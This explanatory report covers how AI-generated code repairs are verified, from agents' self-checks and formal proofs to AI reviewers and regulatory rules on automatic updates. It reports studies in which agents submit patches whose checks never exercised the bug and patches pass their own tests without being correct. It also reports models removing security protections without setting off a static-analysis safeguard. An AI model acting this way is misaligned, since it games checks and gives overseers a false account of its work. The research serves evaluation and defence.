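Wu and colleagues had models write patches for 449 repair tasks and then revise them using generated tests. Of the initial patches that passed the generated tests, 21.8% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 33.0% of GPT-4o's failed other tests the researchers had held back. After revision, each model had 22 more patches that passed the generated tests. But the number that passed those and failed the held-back tests also rose, by 14 for Claude and 13 for GPT-4o, so most of the apparent progress was false. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better.

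Held-back tests can also miss errors. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) took AI-written solutions that had passed the private tests of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and submitted them to the website LeetCode. LeetCode's tests found errors in 20% of the solutions to medium problems and 40% of those to hard ones.

"The patch passed its tests" can therefore mean many things. After examining 33 studies, Wu and colleagues propose recording five kinds of information with each verdict:

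- where the tests came from, and whether the repair system had access to them or their results
- which behaviour they cover
- what determined the expected results, and whether that source shares a model or prompt with the patch
- whether the tests really ran, in which environment, and what happened to errors and timeouts
- who settled disagreements, by what rule, and which cases remain uncertain

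The fourth item can change a result. Nafis (2026), in *Decided or Open?*, looked up archived test results for AI patches that were identical to the developers' fix and so should have passed. On bugs where both GPT-4 and RepairLLaMA, a model specialised in repair, had reproduced the fix, the archive listed 33.5% of GPT-4's copies as failures, compared with 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's. Anyone who trusted these records would have underrated GPT-4.

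Wu and colleagues don't combine the five items into a score, because strength in one doesn't make up for weakness in another. For example, a test the agent never had access to may still rest on the same misreading of the bug report. Wu and colleagues haven't yet tested whether different people would fill in the profile the same way, or whether it leads to better decisions.

### How many of an agent's checks test the bug?

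Agents run many checks of their own while they work, but nearly half of those that pass reveal nothing about the bug. In *Validation Evidence in LLM Repair Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) recorded 3,730 checks by agents running GPT-5.6 Sol on 110 repair tasks. They reran each check on the original faulty program, the agent's version and the developers' fix. A check that tests the bug should fail on the faulty program.

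Suppose a function formats dates wrongly for some countries, and the agent checks only that it returns text. The check passes after the repair, but it would also have passed before.

Of the 2,548 passing checks that Xu and Wu could compare, 1,171 (46.0%) also passed on the faulty program. Another 370 failed on both the faulty program and the developers' fix, so they depended on some detail of the agent's own patch. Only 1,007, or about 40%, detected the bug and accepted the developers' fix.

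Most runs included at least one check that detected the bug. But in 23.8% of runs, the agent submitted a patch even though none of its comparable passing checks had detected the bug. Reminding the agent to consider whether its checks covered the bug reduced this share to 21.4%. Instead telling the agent how its check had turned out on the faulty program reduced it to 13.6%. This feedback took a median of 11 seconds per run and needs only the old version of the program, which a repair system always has.

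The agents solved 65.9% of tasks without any message and 66.8% with the extra information, a difference that could easily be chance. But the quality of an agent's checks helped predict whether its repair was correct, which is useful to whoever has to accept or reject the patch.

### How a proof works

More testing can't always settle whether a patch is right, because tests can only show that it is wrong. Nafis gives an extreme example from a comparison of methods for choosing patches. Almost 35 hours of automated testing could not determine which of two methods was better. They would have tied if every unconfirmed patch were wrong, and more tests could not rule that out. Rerunning the developers' fix took less than an hour and settled the question by showing that some failures had been recorded by mistake.

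A formal proof can show that a program meets its specification for every input it accepts. The specification states mathematically which inputs the program accepts and what must be true of its output. A *proof checker* is a program that verifies the proof, so nobody has to trust the person or AI that wrote it. Dafny and Lean are widely used systems of this kind.

For example, the specification of a function that returns the largest number in a list has two conditions: the result is in the list, and no entry is larger. The program remembers the first entry, then goes through the rest and replaces the remembered number whenever it finds a larger one. The proof that it meets the specification relies on a statement that stays true throughout: after i entries, the remembered number is one of them, and none of them is larger. This is true after the first entry, and each step keeps it true, so it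 is true at the end of the list. The proof covers lists of every length, which no number of tests could do.

Suppose the specification leaves out the first condition. A program that returns the largest number plus one would give 8 for the list 5, 3, 7. No entry is larger than the result, so the program meets the specification, and the checker will accept a proof of this. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) gives an even weaker specification, which requires only that the result not be negative. A program that always returns 0 satisfies it. In both cases the proof is valid, but the specification doesn't describe what the user wanted.

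Vempaty and colleagues found that "verified" code can have almost no specification. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier method for writing verified programs and tested it on 164 simple tasks. The Dafny verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of those contained no statement of what the output should be. Dafny still confirmed basic properties, such as that the programs would stop. Most of them also worked, but the evidence for that came from ordinary tests, which 92.6% of all attempts passed, rather than from the proofs.

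The researchers' own system requires every proof to refer to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of its fully verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. Incomplete specifications could explain these failures, but so could errors in the tests or in translating the programs from Dafny into Rust.

### How well AI systems write proofs

Success rates range from under 10% to over 90%, depending mainly on how much the system has to write itself. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports the later DafnyBench result below, and *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reports the figure for the vericoding benchmark, which has more than 12,000 problems. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) reports the CLEVER result, and Vempaty and colleagues report the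 VeriContest result.

| Benchmark | What the AI system writes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Missing proof hints for an existing program | 68% at release, later 89% for the best model |
| Vericoding benchmark, Lean problems | Program and proof | 27% at release in 2025 |
| CLEVER, sound specifications only | Program and proof | Up to 92.3% in 2026 |
| VeriContest, LeetCode problems | Specification, program and proof | 7.8% in 2026 |

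At least one of the models solved 96% of the DafnyBench problems. The CLEVER problems are short exercises, and the agents that solved them could search Lean's libraries and respond to error messages. When CLEVER's developers first tested it, the best systems completed the whole process, including the specification, for 1 of 161 problems. By the same standard, the agents in the 2026 study completed up to 59.

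That standard requires a proof that the agent's specification is equivalent to a reference specification written by a person. Sosso and colleagues found that 80 of the 161 reference specifications were arguably wrong, and CLEVER's developers accepted all of these findings. Another 13 task descriptions had more than one reasonable reading, so an agent could fail by choosing a different reading from the developers'. On these exercises, the specification is now a bigger obstacle than the proof.

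### Specifying fairness and manipulation

A proof can show that a program follows some fairness rules. For example, it could show that a loan program always gives the same answer if only the applicant's recorded sex changes. But the program could follow this rule and still refuse far more women than men, because other inputs can be proxies for sex.

A specification could instead require equal approval rates across groups, but those depend on who applies, and the program doesn't contain that information. Suppose the program approves everyone who earns more than $40,000. If 60% of applicants in each group earn that much, the rates are equal. If the share in one group falls to 45% the next year, the same program violates the specification. A proof of equal rates would have to assume a particular mix of applicants and would no longer apply once the mix changed.

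Fairness shields avoid this problem because they count actual decisions. But rejecting everyone also meets their specification, the same kind of gap as in the largest-number example.

To cover manipulation, the specification would need a formula for what is in a user's interest. Engineers can write substitutes, such as a rule that a feed may not use the anger a post is predicted to provoke as an input. But a feed that maximises viewing time could follow this rule and still promote angry posts. A proof that the feed always shows the posts with the highest predicted viewing time would show only that it correctly optimises for engagement.

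### Releasing to a few users first

An operator can send a small share of traffic to the new version and keep the old one running for everyone else. If none of n requests fails, the highest failure rate p that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the solution of

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

which is approximately

p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 3,000 requests without a failure, the failure rate is probably below about 1 in 1,000. If it were higher, a run of 3,000 successes would have had less than a 5% chance.

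A service that handles 1,000 requests a minute and sends 1% of them to the new version would test it on 3,000 requests in five hours. But a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean 1,440 failures a day at full traffic. To lower the bound to 1 in a million, the operator needs 3 million requests without a failure. That takes almost seven months at 1% of traffic. It takes about two days at full traffic, but then the release is no longer limited to a few users.

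The rule applies only to requests of the same kind as those tested. Even the original leap-year function would answer 3,000 requests about dates in 2026 correctly, because its errors affect only certain centuries. Ordinary traffic also contains few attacks, so a trial of a security patch can show whether the patch disrupts normal use but not whether it closes the vulnerability.

The requests have to be independent too, because 3,000 nearly identical requests from ten customers provide much less evidence than 3,000 from different customers. The operator will also count a wrong result as a success if nobody notices it.

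### When one model checks another's work

A second AI model can review a patch in minutes, but it may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote it. Suppose that 10% of patches are wrong and a reviewer misses 20% of wrong patches. If the reviewer's errors are unrelated to the author's, 2% of all patches will be wrong and get through. Now suppose that half of the wrong patches result from a misreading that the reviewer shares. It misses all of those and 20% of the others:

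5% + 0.2 × 5% = 6%

The proportion of wrong patches that get through triples, although the reviewer is just as good at finding the mistakes it doesn't share with the author. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that an author and a reviewer from the same model family have this problem when the reviewer has no outside specification, because it can only check the code against the code itself.

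*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share errors, especially when they come from the same developer or are more accurate. On one set of benchmarks, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. With four options per question, random errors would match only a third of the time. Most of the questions were multiple-choice, so the figure may not apply to code review.

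*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested reviewing directly, using 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts) that contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, while one such review plus one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the improvement may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different model. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, did no better than Claude reviewing its own work.

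Song's paper is a single-author preprint, and some of its records are hard to verify. Its result for the mixed pair is still worrying, because two reviews by strong models missed more than 40% of the errors. An IBM study, *Beyond Blind Spots* (2025), found similar rates for AI judges in commercial use. On 100 AI-written programs in COBOL, an old business language, each judge detected between 45% and 63% of the errors. The best result rose to 74% when the judge also received hints from a conventional program that looks for known kinds of mistakes.

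AI reviewers also reject good code. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that they tend to criticise correct programs too much, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse.

Running a test gives better evidence than a second opinion, but only if the test is correct. Suppose a function fails on empty lists and the repair agent overlooks this. It may fix a different case and write a test for that case only, so the wrong patch passes. In *ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a separate agent writes the test without seeing the patch, and the repair agent is not allowed to change the test.

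The tests helped only when a stronger or specially trained model wrote them. A repair agent running a Qwen model solved 61.2% of its tasks without the tests. Its success rate fell to 57.3% with tests written by the same model and rose to 65.3% with tests written by the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. Tao and colleagues then trained one copy of Qwen to write tests and another to make repairs. Together they solved 72.6%, compared with 68.3% for the trained repair agent without tests. Separating the two jobs stops an agent from adjusting the test to fit its patch, but both agents can still misread the bug report in the same way.

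### What human review costs

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2026) advises developers to require both automated tests and human review before merging an AI-generated patch. Human review is also imperfect. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five developers assessing each patch. All five agreed on only 118 patches (62%). These developers had not worked on the projects concerned, so maintainers might have agreed more often.

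Understanding a patch can take as much work as writing one. The agent's patch for mruby, for example, looks reasonable on its own. To discover that it is wrong, a reviewer has to find out why the virtual machine received a bad value, which is most of the work of finding the correct fix. Some patches are easier to judge. If a program crashes because one function never checks for a missing value, a reviewer may be able to approve the added check in a minute.

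Open-source maintainers often have to fit such work into their spare time, as CNCF's *The AI-driven shift in vulnerability discovery* (2026) points out.

Reviews also become less productive as patches improve. Suppose each review takes half an hour and reviewers catch 80% of wrong patches. If 20% of patches are wrong, reviewers catch 16 in 100 reviews, which take 50 hours, or about one every three hours. If only 2% are wrong, they catch 1.6 in the same 50 hours, or about one every 31 hours. Spending that long to catch one wrong patch may still be worthwhile for code that handles payments or medical doses, but it is hard to justify for a program that resizes pictures.

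Smaller changes take less effort to check. OpenAI recommends that users of its Codex Security tool limit each fix to one finding, because this makes the change and its evidence easier to review. A proof can reduce the effort further, since the reviewer has to read only the specification, not the code. For the function that returns the largest number, the specification has two conditions, and the reviewer's main task is to notice if one is missing.

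## What happens when automatic changes accumulate, and what do regulators allow?

A series of updates can make a system much worse even if each one passes a reasonable test, because the small losses each test allows add up. US and EU rules let companies change medical devices and other high-risk systems without a new assessment, but mostly within limits the company described in advance.

### Bio-creep

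Suppose a hospital uses an algorithm that is right for 90% of patients. The hospital accepts an update if the new version is at most one percentage point less accurate than the current one, perhaps because the update is faster or needs fewer blood tests. After ten updates, accuracy could be down to 80%, although no update broke the rule. The hospital might not notice the individual losses, since a test on 1,000 patients measures an accuracy of 90% only to within about two percentage points.

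Drug makers sometimes have to show only that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug becomes the comparison for the next, the standard can fall over time, a problem drug researchers call *bio-creep*. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied the same problem in medical algorithms in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. They consider the risk greater there because software is so easy to change.

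In the simulations, an update had to improve sensitivity (the share of sick patients the algorithm detects) or specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears) without lowering the other by more than five points. Suppose one update lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the next raises sensitivity by 1.25 and lowers specificity by 2.5. Both updates follow the rule, but together they lower each measure by 1.25 points.

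Feng and colleagues simulated a manufacturer that kept proposing such updates. When each proposal only had to be acceptable compared with the latest approved version, sensitivity fell from 78.8% to 71.5% and specificity from 78.7% to 71.9% after about nine approved updates.

One remedy is to compare every update with the original version. In the hospital example, no version could then fall below 89%. In the simulation, this fixed baseline kept both measures at about 78%. But it doesn't protect improvements. If good updates raise the hospital's accuracy to 95%, a later one could lower it to 89% and still pass. When the simulated proposals alternated between getting better and getting worse, both measures ended at 74.9% with the fixed baseline and at 80.1% when updates were compared with the latest version.

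A stricter policy compares each proposal with every version approved so far. It must also limit errors over the whole series of tests, because they accumulate as they do with repeated bias checks. If each independent test has a 5% chance of approving a bad update, the chance that at least one of 15 bad updates gets through is 54%. Feng and colleagues therefore capped the expected number of bad approvals at 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds. Spread evenly, that allows each test an error rate of about 1.3%. Under this policy, the algorithm kept its original performance in the first simulation and its improvements in the second.

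Stricter tests also delay good updates. When every proposal was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the whole period was 75.3% with the error budget and 77.1% when proposals were compared only with the latest version. The policy failed when the ranking of versions changed over time. It approved some proposals that were temporarily better but worse on average, so average sensitivity was 68.7%, compared with 71.2% for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) confirms that such error limits hold only if the distribution of the data stays the same. Hospitals can't count on that, because their patients and treatments change. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review the algorithm thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approval in between.

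Never updating a model isn't safe either. *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study in which performance declined over time in 91% of 128 combinations of models and datasets. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, which replayed patient data from 2018 to 2023, a model retrained every six months was right 85.9% of the time, compared with 83.0% for one that was never retrained. Retraining every three months brought no further gain. Feng and colleagues designed some of their bio-creep simulations to provoke failure, so the simulations show that a sensible-looking rule can fail, but not how often that happens in practice.

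### Repeated revision by a language model

Code can deteriorate in a similar way when a language model keeps revising it. Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten programs in C and Java in which analysis tools and experts had found no vulnerabilities. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to improve each program ten times in a row, always giving it its own latest version. They repeated this with four kinds of request: to make the code faster, add features, improve security, or simply make it better. This produced

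10 programs × 4 kinds of request × 10 rounds = 400 versions

The average number of vulnerabilities per version rose from 2.1 in the first rounds to 6.2 in the last three. Requests for features led to 158 distinct vulnerabilities, and requests for speed led to 124. In one case, the model sped up a memory function by removing the checks that prevented out-of-bounds writes.

Adding features gives any programmer more chances to make mistakes, and the study had no human comparison. The requests to improve security, which are closer to what a repair system does, led to 38 vulnerabilities, about four for each program that had started with none. Only 27% of these rounds, mostly early ones, made the code more secure overall. The abstract also reports a 37.6% increase in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, but the researchers don't show how they calculated it.

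Chen, Bian and colleagues found a similar but less uniform decline in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026). After ten rounds with GPT-4o, 43.7% of 96 sequences contained more vulnerabilities than the original code. With explicit instructions to strengthen security, the share was still 28.6%.

Chen and colleagues tested a safeguard that rejects any revision in which a static analysis tool finds a new vulnerability. With the safeguard, the share of sequences in which the model had removed or weakened a protection without triggering the tool rose from 12.5% to 20.8%. For example, a model can delete a function that validates user input, and the remaining code may not match any pattern the tool recognises. The safeguard may have made this worse by filtering out visible damage and letting the model continue from versions with hidden damage.

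The researchers' own system lists the protections in the code and rejects any revision that removes one. It also requires the code to pass its tests, contain no new detectable vulnerabilities and stay within a limit on the size of the change. Hidden damage fell to 2.1%. They also report that the number of detected vulnerabilities never rose between rounds, but this is weak evidence because their system rejects any revision that would raise that number.

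A third study found that repeated repair mostly helped. Agyekum and Santos (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, had two models write and repair Terraform code, which describes how to set up cloud servers and storage. After each round, the model received error messages from a security scanner and tried again, up to five times. Across 5,968 runs, the share of security checks the code passed rose from 73% to 83.4% after four rounds, then fell to 82.6%. The models probably did better than GPT-4o in the 2025 experiment because they had a list of specific faults to fix instead of a general request to improve the code.

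Some repairs still undid earlier ones. A previously passing check failed after 24.8% of repair steps by a broad count and 5.2% by a strict one. If the code sets up two encrypted storage areas and a repair leaves one unencrypted, the broad count includes this loss but the strict count doesn't, because the encryption check still passes for the other area. Agyekum and Santos prefer the strict count and attribute most of the difference to measurement artefacts. Their example suggests that the strict count misses some real losses, so the true rate is probably between the two. Even at 5.2% per step, five independent steps would have a 23% chance of at least one such loss.

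About a third of the losses in the broad count disappeared in later rounds. Agyekum and Santos recommend stopping after the third.

These experiments used Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, which were available in December 2024, and the older GPT-4o. Current agents write much better patches, so their rates of decline are probably lower, but the experiments can't show by how much. A program can also keep passing its tests while becoming harder to change, so *SlopCodeBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own code, tracks duplicated code and functions that grow too complex.

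### When a correction changes the evidence

A correction that affects people's lives also changes the data later used to judge whether it worked. For example, a hospital alert might predict which patients will deteriorate. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 would deteriorate without extra treatment. The alert flags 80 of them and 80 other patients, so it finds 80% of the patients at risk, and half of its alerts are right.

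Doctors treat everyone the alert flags and prevent 60 of the 80 expected deteriorations. The hospital's records then show 40 patients who deteriorated, 20 with an alert and 20 without. According to these records, the alert found 20 of 40 cases (50%) and was right 20 times out of 160 (12.5%), so it appears less accurate when doctors respond to it more effectively.

A repair system that relied on these records could replace the alert with a dangerous one. In the extreme case, the new version would no longer flag the 60 patients whom the doctors saved. It would raise 100 alerts, 20 of them correct according to the records. Its precision would appear to rise from 12.5% to 20%, and it would still appear to find half of all cases, so it would pass a comparison with the old version, the original or any other version judged on the same records. But in use, it would find only 20 of the 100 patients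 at risk.

Feng and colleagues note that the true outcome may be impossible to measure for a blood test that detects cancer early, because the test result affects what patients and doctors do next.

A hospital can reduce the problem by first running a new alert for a while without showing doctors its results. Once the alert is in use, withholding it for a random sample of patients would give the cleanest evidence, but this may be unethical if the alert saves lives. The hospital can at least record who received treatment and investigate before changing anything. *High Time for Pathology AI* also advises finding the cause of a change in performance before considering retraining, rather than retraining automatically.

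Feedback can also be useful. When a fairness shield approves applicants whom a lender's model would have refused, the lender learns whether they repay, which it could not learn from its earlier records.

### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) traditionally approved only "locked" algorithms, which stay the same after approval, and reviewed later updates separately. It now also accepts a *predetermined change control plan*, in which a manufacturer describes future changes when it applies for approval. The FDA issued its first final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024, according to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance* (2024). It issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025.

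Vecchione explains in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* that a plan includes a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their impact. The manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new application each time. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that other changes can still require a new application.

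For example, Feng and colleagues describe ContaCT, software that looks for signs of a stroke in brain scans and alerts a specialist. It detected 87% of the cases in the manufacturer's evaluation. A plan for such a product might allow retraining on more scans of the same kind, provided the new version still detects at least 87% of cases in a fixed set of scans. An AI system could do the retraining and testing. But if it found that adding patients' medical records improved the results, the manufacturer couldn't release that version under the plan unless the plan covered that change.

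A plan doesn't necessarily prevent bio-creep. The 87% minimum would stop a gradual decline in detection, but a rule that compared each version only with the previous one could allow it.

### Changing high-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has a similar exception for "high-risk" systems, which include AI for hiring and credit scoring and AI in many medical devices. These systems need a conformity assessment, a check that they meet the Act's requirements, before they go on the market. The provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) carries out many of these assessments itself, so they are often a weaker control than FDA approval.

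A *substantial modification* requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Article 43(4) exempts changes to systems that keep learning in use if the provider determined and documented those changes in advance. An unplanned repair doesn't need a new assessment either if it affects neither compliance nor purpose.

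Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, or reduce it as far as possible. A lender's model that learned only from the loans it had approved could create such a feedback loop. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, override their outputs and stop them. It doesn't require a person to approve every update, but overseers will have trouble understanding the limits of a system that changes every hour.

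In 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act but left these four provisions unchanged. The amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text. They postponed the requirements for high-risk systems, including those on oversight and feedback:

| Systems | Requirements apply from |
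|---|---|
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Other systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. This may discourage some repairs, because a company could avoid the new requirements by leaving an old, biased credit model alone instead of thoroughly redesigning it.

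### Sensitive data for finding bias

EU data protection law restricts the use of some data needed to measure bias, such as people's ethnicity, religion and health. The AI Act originally made an exception for providers of high-risk systems who needed such data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this exception to organisations that use those systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems and models. The article already applies, so they can check for bias before the high-risk requirements take effect.

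The exception applies only if the organisation can show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must protect the information, limit who can access it and record why using it was necessary. It may not share the information with other parties, and it must delete it once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

These conditions suit an occasional audit better than permanent correction. A fairness shield that balances ethnic groups needs each new applicant's ethnicity for as long as it runs, and it is unclear when the bias counts as "corrected" if it would return without the shield. The ban on sharing could also prevent a company from sending the data to an AI repair service run by another firm. Sex and age are not among these specially protected categories, so a company can check how a system treats men and women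 without using the exception, though it must still follow ordinary data protection rules.

### Room for unsupervised rewriting

Neither the FDA's approach nor the AI Act bans automatic updates. Both leave room for a repair system that chooses among changes its operator has planned, tests them by an agreed method and releases those that pass. They leave much less room for a system that invents its own changes to a medical device or hiring tool, because nobody can describe those changes in advance.

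Under the AI Act, a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system it bought also becomes the system's provider, with the provider's legal duties. An employer could therefore take on those duties by letting an AI agent rewrite its hiring software.

Many algorithms that a repair system might change fall outside these rules. The AI Act's high-risk requirements don't cover ordinary software without AI or, generally, the ranking of social media feeds. A platform could let an AI system rewrite its ranking algorithm every night without a conformity assessment, even though manipulation by a feed is harder to detect than most faults in a medical device.

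An unplanned repair to a high-risk system requires a new assessment unless it leaves compliance unaffected. A patch that corrects a memory fault in a hiring tool normally wouldn't require one, but a patch that also changes which applicants the tool rejects might. The operator has to know which kind of patch it is, and passing the usual tests isn't enough to establish that.
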